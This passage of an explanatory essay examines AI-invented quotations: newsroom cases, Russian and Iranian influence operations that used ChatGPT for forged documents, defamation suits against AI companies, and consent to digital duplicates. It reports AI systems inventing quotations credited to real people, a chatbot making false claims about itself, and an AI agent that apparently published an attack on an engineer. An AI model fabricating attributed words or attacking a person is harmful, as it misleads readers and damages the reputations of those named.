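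Rosenbaum says the AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. This fits the McIntyre quotation well, because a model asked to improve a paragraph can easily rewrite the words inside quotation marks too. It fits the two Barrett quotations less well, since neither was in the book cited for it. Rosenbaum also used AI to summarise documents, and a summary put in quotation marks would explain those two more naturally. The drafts and chat records might show which happened in each case.

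The book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that the early AI errors were easy to catch because links led nowhere or articles had false identifying numbers. The errors that survived read cleanly. Models are good at producing fluent, relevant sentences attributed to suitable experts. An editor who reads for sense and style has no reason to stop at such a sentence, so even careful editing can miss convincing inventions. For the new edition, Rosenbaum quoted Swisher again and confirmed the wording with her by text message.

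In his October essay, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, crediting it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit to ChatGPT is accurate, since it wrote the words. But the reply is poor evidence of what OpenAI thinks, because a chatbot can compose a plausible position for its maker just as it can for a psychologist.

### A politician's views turned into a quotation

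On 14 April 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article attributed the remark to a March speech, ran on page A7 of the printed paper, and was corrected on 1 May.

According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the error occurred because an AI tool summarized Poilievre's political opinions and presented the summary as something he had said. The editors wrote that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The corrected article quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, and the editors noted that he did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech.

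The AI tool put quotation marks around what was at best a paraphrase, much as Hall did with Voltaire. This was the reverse of what the Delaware lawyer did when he deleted the quotation marks from his brief. Even if the summary was fair, the article still got the word wrong, and in political reporting the choice of word is often what makes a statement newsworthy. A politician may criticise colleagues who change sides without insulting them, and readers will judge the politician partly on that choice.

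A reader seems to have noticed the problem first and replied to the reporter on social media the day after publication, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Unpublished's repost of an article by Michelle Cyca of the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*. The correction came more than two weeks after that reply. The newspaper had nothing to add when Columbia Journalism Review asked about the note. It did send its freelance contributors a reminder about what they must not submit, although the reporter in this case was its own Canada bureau chief, not a freelancer.

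### False quotations credited to a blog post that was available to read

Poilievre's supposed remark came from a tool that was summarising. The technology site Ars Technica published false quotations after a reporter tried to copy a source's exact words, which sounds much safer than summarising.

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica ran an article about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. The article presented several sentences as quotations from Shambaugh's blog post about the incident. Shambaugh, whom the site had not contacted, said in a statement reproduced by Techdirt that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". Two days after publication, the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and retracted the article. The note called this a serious failure and said the site's written policy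 already reflected the risks of relying too heavily on AI tools. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed the reporter.

According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter said he had been ill with a fever and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". The original was on the web, so the model did not need to reproduce it from memory. But a language model copies a passage by generating the words again, unlike a copy-and-paste command. Having the source in the model's context makes the right tokens very probable, and modern models usually copy short passages accurately, but they can still drift into paraphrase. If a tool fails to open the page, the model may have only the topic and the speaker's name to work from.

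A reporter can check each quotation by searching the blog post for its exact words. This takes a few seconds, and the reporter doesn't have to judge whether the sentence sounds like the engineer. The same check would have worked for the Barrett quotations, given an electronic copy of her book.

### Experts who never wrote the cited article, or never existed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group often quoted in the press, has found a series of invented quotations attributed to it. In September 2025, EFF described a June article on the news site WinBuzzer that quoted EFF's Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she had never written. The same journalist reused the quotation in July and August. He had also quoted EFF's director of cybersecurity, Eva Galperin, from another publication that did not exist.

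Both quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card". It is more likely that a model produced the phrase twice than that two colleagues happened to use it within a fortnight, because it is a stock phrase for a digital rights advocate complaining about a large company. The journalist admitted that the quotations were bogus and said he used AI tools for "research/source analysis/citations", so this case began with a search for sources. The search returned a false quotation with a false link, which made the quotation look sourced. Opening the link would have exposed it. By August the quotation had appeared in three articles, and Hall's line became famous through the same kind of repetition on a larger scale.

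Invented quotations sometimes misrepresent a person's views. Another site, WebProNews, credited McSherry with a statement from an article in The Verge that EFF could not find, and EFF says the statement is "not at all in line" with its position. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* reports that several websites attributed invented comments to Emily Bell, a real journalism researcher, in articles about Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. One of the articles carried the byline of John Anderson, a real journalist who had no connection with the site.

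Some of the EFF experts quoted in the press are invented. In June 2025, the *Arabian Post* quoted a privacy advocate at EFF whom nobody there remembers. A year later, EFF found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five non-existent EFF staff members within two months. After EFF complained, the site also quoted a non-existent executive director, according to the full post, which Techdirt republished. EFF leaves open whether the site used AI or made the people up by hand, so we don't know what a model was asked to do, if one was used. Strictly, these are not fabricated quotations, because they aren't attributed to a real person. They rely on the reputation of a real organisation, and only that organisation can confirm that the expert doesn't exist.

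The publications' own checks missed these errors. A reporter from another organisation asked Rosenbaum for a source, a reader questioned a remark attributed to Poilievre, and Shambaugh and EFF recognised words they had never written. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent living people who follow what others write about them and have the means to object. If a model invents a sentence for a minor nineteenth-century official, only a historian who happens to check would catch it.

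### Forgery on purpose

In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America, which it named "Dark Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and at least some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials.

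This case began with a request for new text, so it is closer to composing in someone's voice than any of the newspaper errors. The operators wanted a text whose claimed origin was false. The model had not misremembered a document, and the operators had not mistaken its output for a real one. They already knew the words were invented, so they would have learned nothing from a warning, and they could have deleted it before releasing the document.

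NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the fakes were a small part of the operators' use of ChatGPT, which was mostly to write reports for their superiors. In those reports they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive nationalist leader. A Peruvian news outlet did report one such event, and Polish coverage of it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operators also took credit for some events they had not caused, so their account of their success is unreliable. But the Peruvian episode suggests that a false claim to speak for an institution can have as much effect as an invented quotation from a politician.

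The operators of an Iranian campaign in the same report instead invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Small and midsize outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The deception was in the bylines rather than in attributing invented words to a real person. The writing only had to be good enough for an editor to accept.

Forgers can also credit real writing to people who didn't write it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body that appears to have been at the centre of another Russian operation. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council, none of whom had heard of it. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but much of the scholarship on the site appears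 to have been copied from real academic work and credited to the wrong people.

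## Defamation by invented quotation

People who are falsely quoted can sometimes sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Judges worked out how to treat false quotations decades ago, in cases against journalists. Since 2023, several people have also sued chatbot companies. One of them lost in Georgia in 2025, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed another suit to go ahead.

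### What the person named has to prove

Defamation law varies by US state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated it to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. These elements could be at issue if a user types "Dear friends," and a senator's name, and the chatbot invents a letter in which the senator admits taking bribes.

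If the senator never took a bribe, the letter contains a false statement of fact. An invented letter in which the senator only expresses contempt for the voters would also contain a false statement of fact. An opinion usually can't be defamatory, because nobody can prove it false, but whether the senator expressed that opinion is a matter of fact. The false statement must also be damaging, so the senator would have no case over an invented letter congratulating a local football team.

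The senator is identifiable by name and office, but a name alone can point to the wrong person. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the technologist Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft over a Bing search using ChatGPT that confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. If a model writes a confession under a common name, it may harm somebody the user has never heard of.

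The second element, which lawyers call publication, is met when the statement reaches even one person other than its subject. The chatbot's reply to a single user therefore counts, unless that user is the senator. The tenant with the broken boiler is also the user, so a bad draft can't defame the tenant until someone else reads it. It could defame the landlord, though, if the model adds a false accusation and the tenant sends it to the housing authority.

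Fault is the hardest element to apply to a language model. A private person usually has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, stress that AI does not act consciously or with purpose. The senator would therefore have to show that people at the company acted with this knowledge or recklessness, but they normally haven't seen the letter before the user does.

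Harm can mean lost business, lost standing or distress. According to *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most states allow a claim for libel, which is defamation in writing, even if the plaintiff can't show a particular financial loss. On matters of public concern, however, the Constitution requires the plaintiff to prove actual malice before a court can presume damage.

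### How a false quotation does damage

The leading case on false quotations is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after advancing his own theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped several interviews with him and wrote a long article for *The New Yorker*, with lengthy passages in quotation marks. Masson sued, saying she had altered his words and made him look bad.

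The Court explained that a fabricated quotation can injure someone in two ways. It can attribute a false claim to them, as when a newspaper quotes an official admitting to a criminal conviction that never happened. Readers may also infer a bad character, or an attitude the person doesn't hold, just from believing that the person said it. The Court's example was John Lennon's real remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented it, it could have hurt Lennon even if the comparison was accurate. Readers also find a quotation easier to believe than an accusation, since people rarely volunteer things that make them look arrogant or dishonest.

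A chatbot can easily cause the second kind of injury without stating anything false about the world. In the senator's letter, it might get every figure about a benefit cut right but add a sneer at the people who will lose money, which a check of the figures alone would miss.

Malcolm had altered real statements, so the Court also had to decide how much alteration the law allows. It held that even a deliberate change to a speaker's words is not a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning of the statement. Correcting grammar is therefore safe. The Court rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which let a journalist put words in quotation marks if they were a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. In one disputed passage, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that two senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo". On the tapes he had said, more mildly,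 that he was too junior for them to want to be seen with him. The Court thought a jury could find that the difference was material.

Masson still lost in the end. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that the jury in the second of two later trials found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had been reckless.

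The rule against rational interpretations is relevant to AI summaries presented as quotations, like the one attributed to Pierre Poilievre. A fair summary is not a defence in itself if the quoted words are materially worse than anything the politician said. But if a senator has often opposed a bridge toll and a model invents a sentence opposing it politely, the senator probably has no claim, because readers still learn the senator's real position.

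Even an accurate quotation can be defamatory. LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel*, a summary of a federal appeal, describes a broadcast in which a preacher appeared to boast about his wealth. The words were his, but in the sermon he had been speaking as a hypothetical character. The appeal court applied *Masson* and compared the clip's meaning with that of the original. The lower court had wrongly compared the clip with the preacher's actual wealth. A model can mislead in the same way as the broadcast if it recalls a damning sentence from a speech but omits that the speaker was reading an opponent's letter aloud.

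*Masson* also recognizes that quotation marks don't always indicate a speaker's actual words. The Court noted that Malcolm's article gave readers no clue that the quotations were anything but real conversation, and that the magazine had a reputation for careful fact-checking. Unlike a comedy sketch, a chatbot's answer to "What did the senator say about the toll?" usually gives readers no clue that a quotation is invented.

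### Parody that nobody takes for fact

In 1983 *Hustler* printed a fake Campari advertisement containing an invented interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. MTSU's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* records that the words "ad parody — not to be taken seriously" appeared at the bottom of the page and that the table of contents listed the piece as fiction.

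Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his defamation claim because it found that the parody could not "reasonably be understood as describing actual facts" about him. It did award him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award in 1988. The Court held that a public figure who sues for emotional distress over a publication must show, as in a defamation case, that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

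The Falwell interview was so outrageous that few readers would have believed it even without a label, so it is hard to say how much the label mattered. Most invented continuations are much more plausible, so readers depend far more on a label to know they are invented.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first of the suits against AI companies to produce a detailed decision. The dispute began on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, wanted help with a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed it against the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl sat on the group's board. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary.

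Riehl then started a new conversation, gave ChatGPT only a link to the same complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access. Riehl kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary that described a suit against Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's, for defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The real complaint made no such accusation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters alleged in his own suit that ChatGPT had also produced a fake complaint naming him as a defendant. That was attributed text too, because it purported to be the foundation's filing.

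On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it. OpenAI had warned users at sign-up, in its terms of use and below the text box that ChatGPT could be wrong about people and facts. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her finding that Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link, and its information stopped well before the complaint. Riehl had the real complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason added that the summary had no defamatory meaning because Riehl had not believed it.

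This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl. A student who has never caught a chatbot inventing something, and has no original to check against, has less reason to doubt its replies. Walters's lawyers argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool and that nobody reads a research tool as fiction. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects Cason's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. A warning that appears under every reply also doesn't help the user tell the bad replies from the good ones.

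Walters had to prove that OpenAI was negligent. He argued that a careful company would not release a system that it knew made up false statements about people. Cason replied that this rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, however hard it tried to avoid them, which would be strict liability and require no fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Cason also classed him as a public figure, at least on this subject, so he needed to prove actual malice, but nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this reply would be false.

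**Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He couldn't recover punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction or retraction first and he never had.

Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it settles little. He points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind cannot succeed. He also worries about judging negligence by industry practice, since OpenAI is large enough to set the standard and smaller developers may not be able to afford to meet it.

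### Later suits against AI companies

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger case than Walters because he had complained to Google. He sued the company in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products that falsely connected him with sexual assaults, criminal convictions and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Her decision in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) notes that Google does not claim the statements are true.

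At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so Adams's decision is not a finding that Google defamed anyone. Google had also agreed to assume, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Within those limits, Adams treated three points differently from Cason.

- **Belief.** Delaware law doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that any reader believed the statement. It is enough that a reader would understand it as damaging.
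- **Disclaimers.** Google relied on its warnings to users, but Adams had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them. She left the matter until both sides have exchanged evidence.
- **Knowledge.** Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and wrote to it on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter. If the letters reached the people responsible and they did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

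Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the chatbot's statements about itself. It allegedly said that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. She called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before seeing evidence. The chatbot's statements are poor evidence by themselves, because a model can invent a seven-digit figure as easily as a quotation, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to trust its account of its own design. Google's records should show whether either claim is true.

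The other American suits have produced less case law. Starbuck had sued Meta over a different chatbot, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes that case as settled. Haynes Boone reports that the court sent Battle's claim against Microsoft to private arbitration. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-generated search summary that, it alleges, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, and if it can prove that, it will avoid the problem that defeated Walters's claim for damages. The court does not appear to have ruled on Google's liability yet.

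In all these cases, the plaintiff objects mainly to a model's statements about them, not to words it attributed to them. For an invented quotation, a court would probably draw on both these cases and *Masson*. It would ask whether the user had reason to believe the quotation marks enclosed the person's actual words, whether those words made the person look worse than anything they had said, and what the company knew.

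### The argument for making developers liable

The best-known argument for liability comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh. In March 2023 he asked ChatGPT about people in the news. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that ChatGPT falsely claimed one of them, whom Volokh calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and supported the claim with an invented quotation from Reuters. The quotation made the accusation more convincing and also attributed a false report to Reuters.

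Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, argues that ordinary defamation law already covers such cases. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. He argues that it doesn't protect a company that runs a chatbot, because the chatbot's false statements come from the company's own software. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a discussion with Volokh about the Starbuck case, takes the same position. A misquotation the model recalled would be a harder case than one it invented, because the words originally came from somebody else's website.

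Volokh doesn't think disclaimers solve the problem. In an excerpt from *Large Libel Models* on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he points out that a disclaimer can't work as a contractual waiver against the person defamed. R.R., for example, never accepted the terms of use, though the user may have. Volokh also argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. A neighbour who passes on a rumour about an affair, adding that it may not be true, can still ruin somebody's reputation.

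Volokh sees two ways to establish fault. Once someone tells a company that its model keeps making a particular false statement, the company knows the statement is false, and failing to block it could amount to actual malice. A private person could instead argue that the company designed the model negligently by leaving out a feasible precaution. The First Amendment would not prevent either claim. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) thinks the amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exception for defamation.

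OpenAI argued in *Walters* that, given its warnings, users should not take the output as a statement of fact. The American Enterprise Institute compares this defence with the Falwell parody, where readers could see that the interview was a joke. The comparison seems weak to me as a general defence of chatbots, because people ask them factual questions and usually want factual answers.

The objection about cost is more serious. Volokh accepts that liability could be expensive, partly because judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs are feasible, as they already do in suits over cars and medicines. A developer worried about liability might also block a person's name altogether, which would stop true statements as well as false ones. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* testified that a developer can't feasibly check each reply for accuracy as the model writes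 it.

Quotations are easier to check than most other claims. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a law clinic at New York University urged Cason to ask whether OpenAI could have used a safer design. The software could search a quotation's cited source for the exact words before showing them to the user. This would probably have caught the Reuters quotation, though it would not settle every case, because some genuine remarks are not online. Volokh's argument from notice works less well here. It suits a false claim that a model repeats for months, as in Starbuck's complaint, but when a model invents a letter once for one user, no one can object in time.

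### European routes

German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding the company at fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued such an order against xAI over a claim its chatbot Grok made about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that another German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI-generated search summaries, and that Google is contesting the ruling.

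German law protects people from invented quotations more directly than American law does. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented interview with her in a weekly paper. The court treated the invention as a violation of her right to decide how she presented herself. A German plaintiff may therefore have a claim over a false quotation that an American court would consider harmless.

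Data protection law offers a different route. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb cited this rule in a complaint to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having killed two of his children. He didn't have to show that anyone else had seen the reply or thought less of him. Correcting the error is hard, though, because the model has no stored entry about the man that OpenAI could edit.

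English law is less favorable to plaintiffs. Tedone explains that they must show serious harm to their reputation, which would be difficult if only one user saw the statement and didn't believe it. English courts also haven't decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's output.

### A forger, a satirist and a dead president

Suppose a user asks a model for a fake confession by a senator and posts it as real. The user knows it is false, so the senator can prove actual malice. The developer is harder to sue, because its model communicated the confession only to someone who already knew it was invented. A journalist who publishes an invented quotation in good faith is also harder to sue than the user, but AEI suggests that a newspaper which republishes a chatbot's false statement is more likely to be liable than the company behind the chatbot. A private person might win by showing that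 the newspaper failed to check the quotation, while a senator would have to prove actual malice, which requires more than carelessness.

A satirist who publishes a clearly labelled sketch is legally safe in the United States, as *Hustler* was. If someone else crops out the label and posts the speech as news, the senator's claim would be against that person.

The dead generally can't be defamed under American law, and their relatives can't sue unless the statement also damages the relatives themselves. Robert Lincoln could call Whitney's version of the Lost Speech false, but he had no claim for his father's reputation. Europe's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead either. German law gives them some protection and makes it a crime to disparage a dead person's memory. Laws on consent and digital replicas may add other limits.

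### False quotations that the law ignores

Defamation law protects the person named, so a model that avoided only defamation would still mislead many of its users. It could invent a wise remark for Lincoln, a kind one for a senator or a dull one for a professor. None of them would have a good claim in an American court, but a student who quoted any of these remarks as real would be wrong.

The fault rules also determine when a company should pay, which matters less to a model's design. Courts make it difficult for public figures to win so that people can criticise the powerful without fear of a lawsuit over an honest mistake. But a model should be at least as careful with a senator's words as with a neighbour's, because more people will read the senator's supposed statement and some may base their vote on it.

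Concern about defamation can also make a model too cautious. If a senator insulted voters in a recorded speech, quoting the insult accurately and in context is not defamatory, even if it embarrasses the senator. If a voter asks for the senator's exact words, the model should provide them and cite the source.

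## Consent to being written for

In 1958 the publisher Julian Messner brought out *The Warren Spahn Story*, a children's biography of a famous baseball pitcher. The author had not interviewed Spahn and filled the book with invented conversations. The portrait was flattering and even credited Spahn with a Bronze Star he had never won. Spahn sued, and New York's highest court upheld an award of damages and an injunction against the book, although the book had probably done his reputation more good than harm.

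Consent here means permission to write words under someone's name. Spahn had not given it, and kind words did not make up for that. A person can also object to words that are accurate and honestly labelled. Suppose a novelist has refused for years to comment on a war, and a chatbot user asks for an essay about it in the novelist's voice. The chatbot correctly infers the novelist's opinion from old interviews and states at the top that the essay is invented. The essay deceives nobody and does not damage the novelist's reputation. It also copies no sentences from the novels, and copyright does not protect a style or a name. The novelist may still mind, having chosen not to comment on the war.

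Permission doesn't make a text true. A senator who lets an aide write a speech has consented to it even if the aide gets a figure wrong. This kind of consent doesn't apply when a model recites a speech the senator really gave, because the model isn't composing anything.

### The argument for requiring permission

The case for always asking first can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

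1. People have a strong interest in controlling what others say in their name.
2. A model that invents a continuation under someone's name without permission takes some of that control away.
3. This interest outweighs the user's interest in having the text.
4. So a model should not invent text under a real person's name without that person's permission.

Premise 1 is plausible because people use their names to commit themselves. They sign petitions, apologies and contracts, and others hold them to what they signed. The organisers of an open letter ask every signatory, including those certain to agree, because a signature added on a correct guess would still be invalid. But the interest covers only what others say in a person's name, not what they say about the person, so a critic needs no permission to describe a senator's record or predict the senator's next vote.

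How much control a continuation takes from a person (premise 2) depends on whether anyone treats the words as the person's own. An unlabelled letter in a senator's name, posted on social media, can force the senator to answer for opinions they don't hold. A labelled speech leaves the senator's record unchanged, but much like the novelist, the senator no longer decides which subjects are written about in their voice. An impressionist causes the same small loss, but a model can cause it many more times, and someone searching for the senator's views might eventually find more imitations than real speeches.

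Premise 3 is the weakest because it gives the same answer for every use. A teacher preparing a mock debate has a stronger reason to set against the person's interests than a user who wants a celebrity's endorsement for a diet pill, who has little. The user's reason should be judged by the benefit of having the words in that person's voice, since a model could often give the same information or criticism in its own.

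### Satire, teaching and debate practice

A politician has good reason to refuse permission for a sketch that makes them look ridiculous, so a strict consent rule would let the targets of satire decide whether it appears. Defamation law allows parody that nobody takes for fact, and there is no good reason for a consent rule to block it. Such a rule would also obstruct debate practice, because a campaign can't expect an opponent to help it rehearse against them. The opponent loses almost nothing if the campaign keeps the text private.

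Teachers usually can't ask for consent, since most of the people in a history lesson are dead. An imagined letter from Lincoln can help students if they compare it with his real ones. Inventing testimony is riskier. The USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of interviews with Holocaust survivors, has an exhibit called Dimensions in Testimony, for which survivors recorded answers to hundreds of questions. When a visitor asks something, software picks the recorded answer that fits best. The survivors agreed to take part, and every word is theirs. A language model trained on the same interviews could answer questions the survivors were never asked, but it would have to make up testimony about events that some people already deny.

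Political advertisers also appeal to the freedom to criticise the powerful. In March, during the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. According to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*, the video lasted 85 seconds and showed a realistic fake Talarico reading his old social media posts and commenting on them. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, noted that the committee had never before shown such a lifelike fake candidate talking for so long. PolitiFact confirmed that Talarico wrote the posts, but the footage of him reading them was fake.

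The campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, went further with an ad called "King James", in which a fake Talarico gives a speech the real one never gave. As The Advocate describes it, he rewrites the opening of the Bible and says he hates his own religion.

The March ad mixed real posts with invented comments, so a viewer who looks up one of the posts and finds it is real may trust the comments too. The ad carried the words "AI GENERATED" on screen, but critics called them easy to miss. "King James" is more absurd, as parodies usually are, but Talarico has spoken in public about God and gender, so a viewer who half remembers that might believe the rest.

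A lifelike video with a faint label can deceive voters about what a candidate said, and that is a better objection to these ads than Talarico's lack of consent. He would presumably have refused permission for a fair and funny sketch too. For politicians acting in their public role, then, a model's developer should worry more about deception than about permission.

### A philosopher who gave permission

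The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to let researchers build a model of him. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, describe working with him and fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3, or training it further, on his complete works. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser says they chose Dennett over someone like Kant partly because he was alive and they could ask him what he thought of the answers.

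Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported the main experiment in 2023. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Participants then saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his own answers 51 per cent of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80 per cent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people without this background did little better than chance at telling the model's answers from those of "an actual human philosopher".

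GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so experts would probably find the task harder now. Even in 2023, a Dennett scholar who found one of these answers under Dennett's name could easily have quoted it as Dennett's own, so his permission did not reduce the need for a label.

Dennett agreed to the project before the model wrote anything, but that didn't make him the author of its answers. He thought most of them were pretty good, though a few plainly misstated his views, and he would have put his name to some of the best. Endorsing an answer is a second, more specific kind of consent, which he could give only after reading it.

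In a 2023 essay, Dennett called machines that pass as people "counterfeit people" and the "most dangerous artifacts in human history", and he wanted a ban on making them. His part in the experiment is consistent with this view, because the experts knew that four of every five answers came from a machine. He died in April 2024, so he can no longer change his mind or answer anyone who wants to use the model for something new.

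### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm regard the Dennett model as an acceptable "digital duplicate", by which they mean a partial recreation of a real person that can act to some degree without human control. In 2024 they proposed a principle meant to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. It permits the creation and use of a duplicate under five conditions:

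- **Consent.** The person knows who is copying them and why, can try the duplicate before others use it, and can withdraw permission later.
- **Value.** The duplicate does somebody some good, however slight, and the good is one that others could recognise. A fraudster's profit doesn't count.
- **Transparency.** People who deal with the duplicate know what it is.
- **Mitigation.** Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
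- **No need for the real person.** A duplicate shouldn't sit and chat with a busy person's spouse every evening, because the spouse wants that person's attention.

Danaher and Nyholm claim that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, but not that each condition is necessary. A duplicate made without consent could therefore still be acceptable on other grounds. For example, they allow that research on a dead politician might justify an exception.

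Danaher and Nyholm are stricter about private amusement, such as making a duplicate of one's boss to shout at. They argue that this differs from throwing darts at the boss's picture because the duplicate is unlikely to stay private and takes far more personal data to build. These worries are reasonable for a chatbot built from years of someone's emails, but less persuasive when a user asks a general chatbot for one angry paragraph in the boss's voice. The paragraph could leak, as a picture could, but the model needs little more than the user's own description to write it.

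The consent condition is also harder to meet for a duplicate than for a single letter. A senator can read a letter before agreeing to it, but a duplicate keeps answering new questions, so the senator has to agree without knowing what it will say. Testing the duplicate first helps, but a few good answers don't guarantee that later ones will be good.

Danaher and Nyholm expect mitigation to be the hardest condition to satisfy, since digital files are easy to copy and almost impossible to recall. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that ethical conditions like these need enforceable legal rights to back them.

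### Grammarly's unwitting experts

A dispute in March 2026 concerned hundreds of people whose names the writing assistant Grammarly had used without asking them. Grammarly had introduced a feature called Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, describes how it worked in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026). The software displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then a message that it was applying ideas from a named person, such as Angwin. It put the expert's name next to a passage with short advice, for example to sharpen the opening. Clicking on the advice brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert and a button for inserting sample text.

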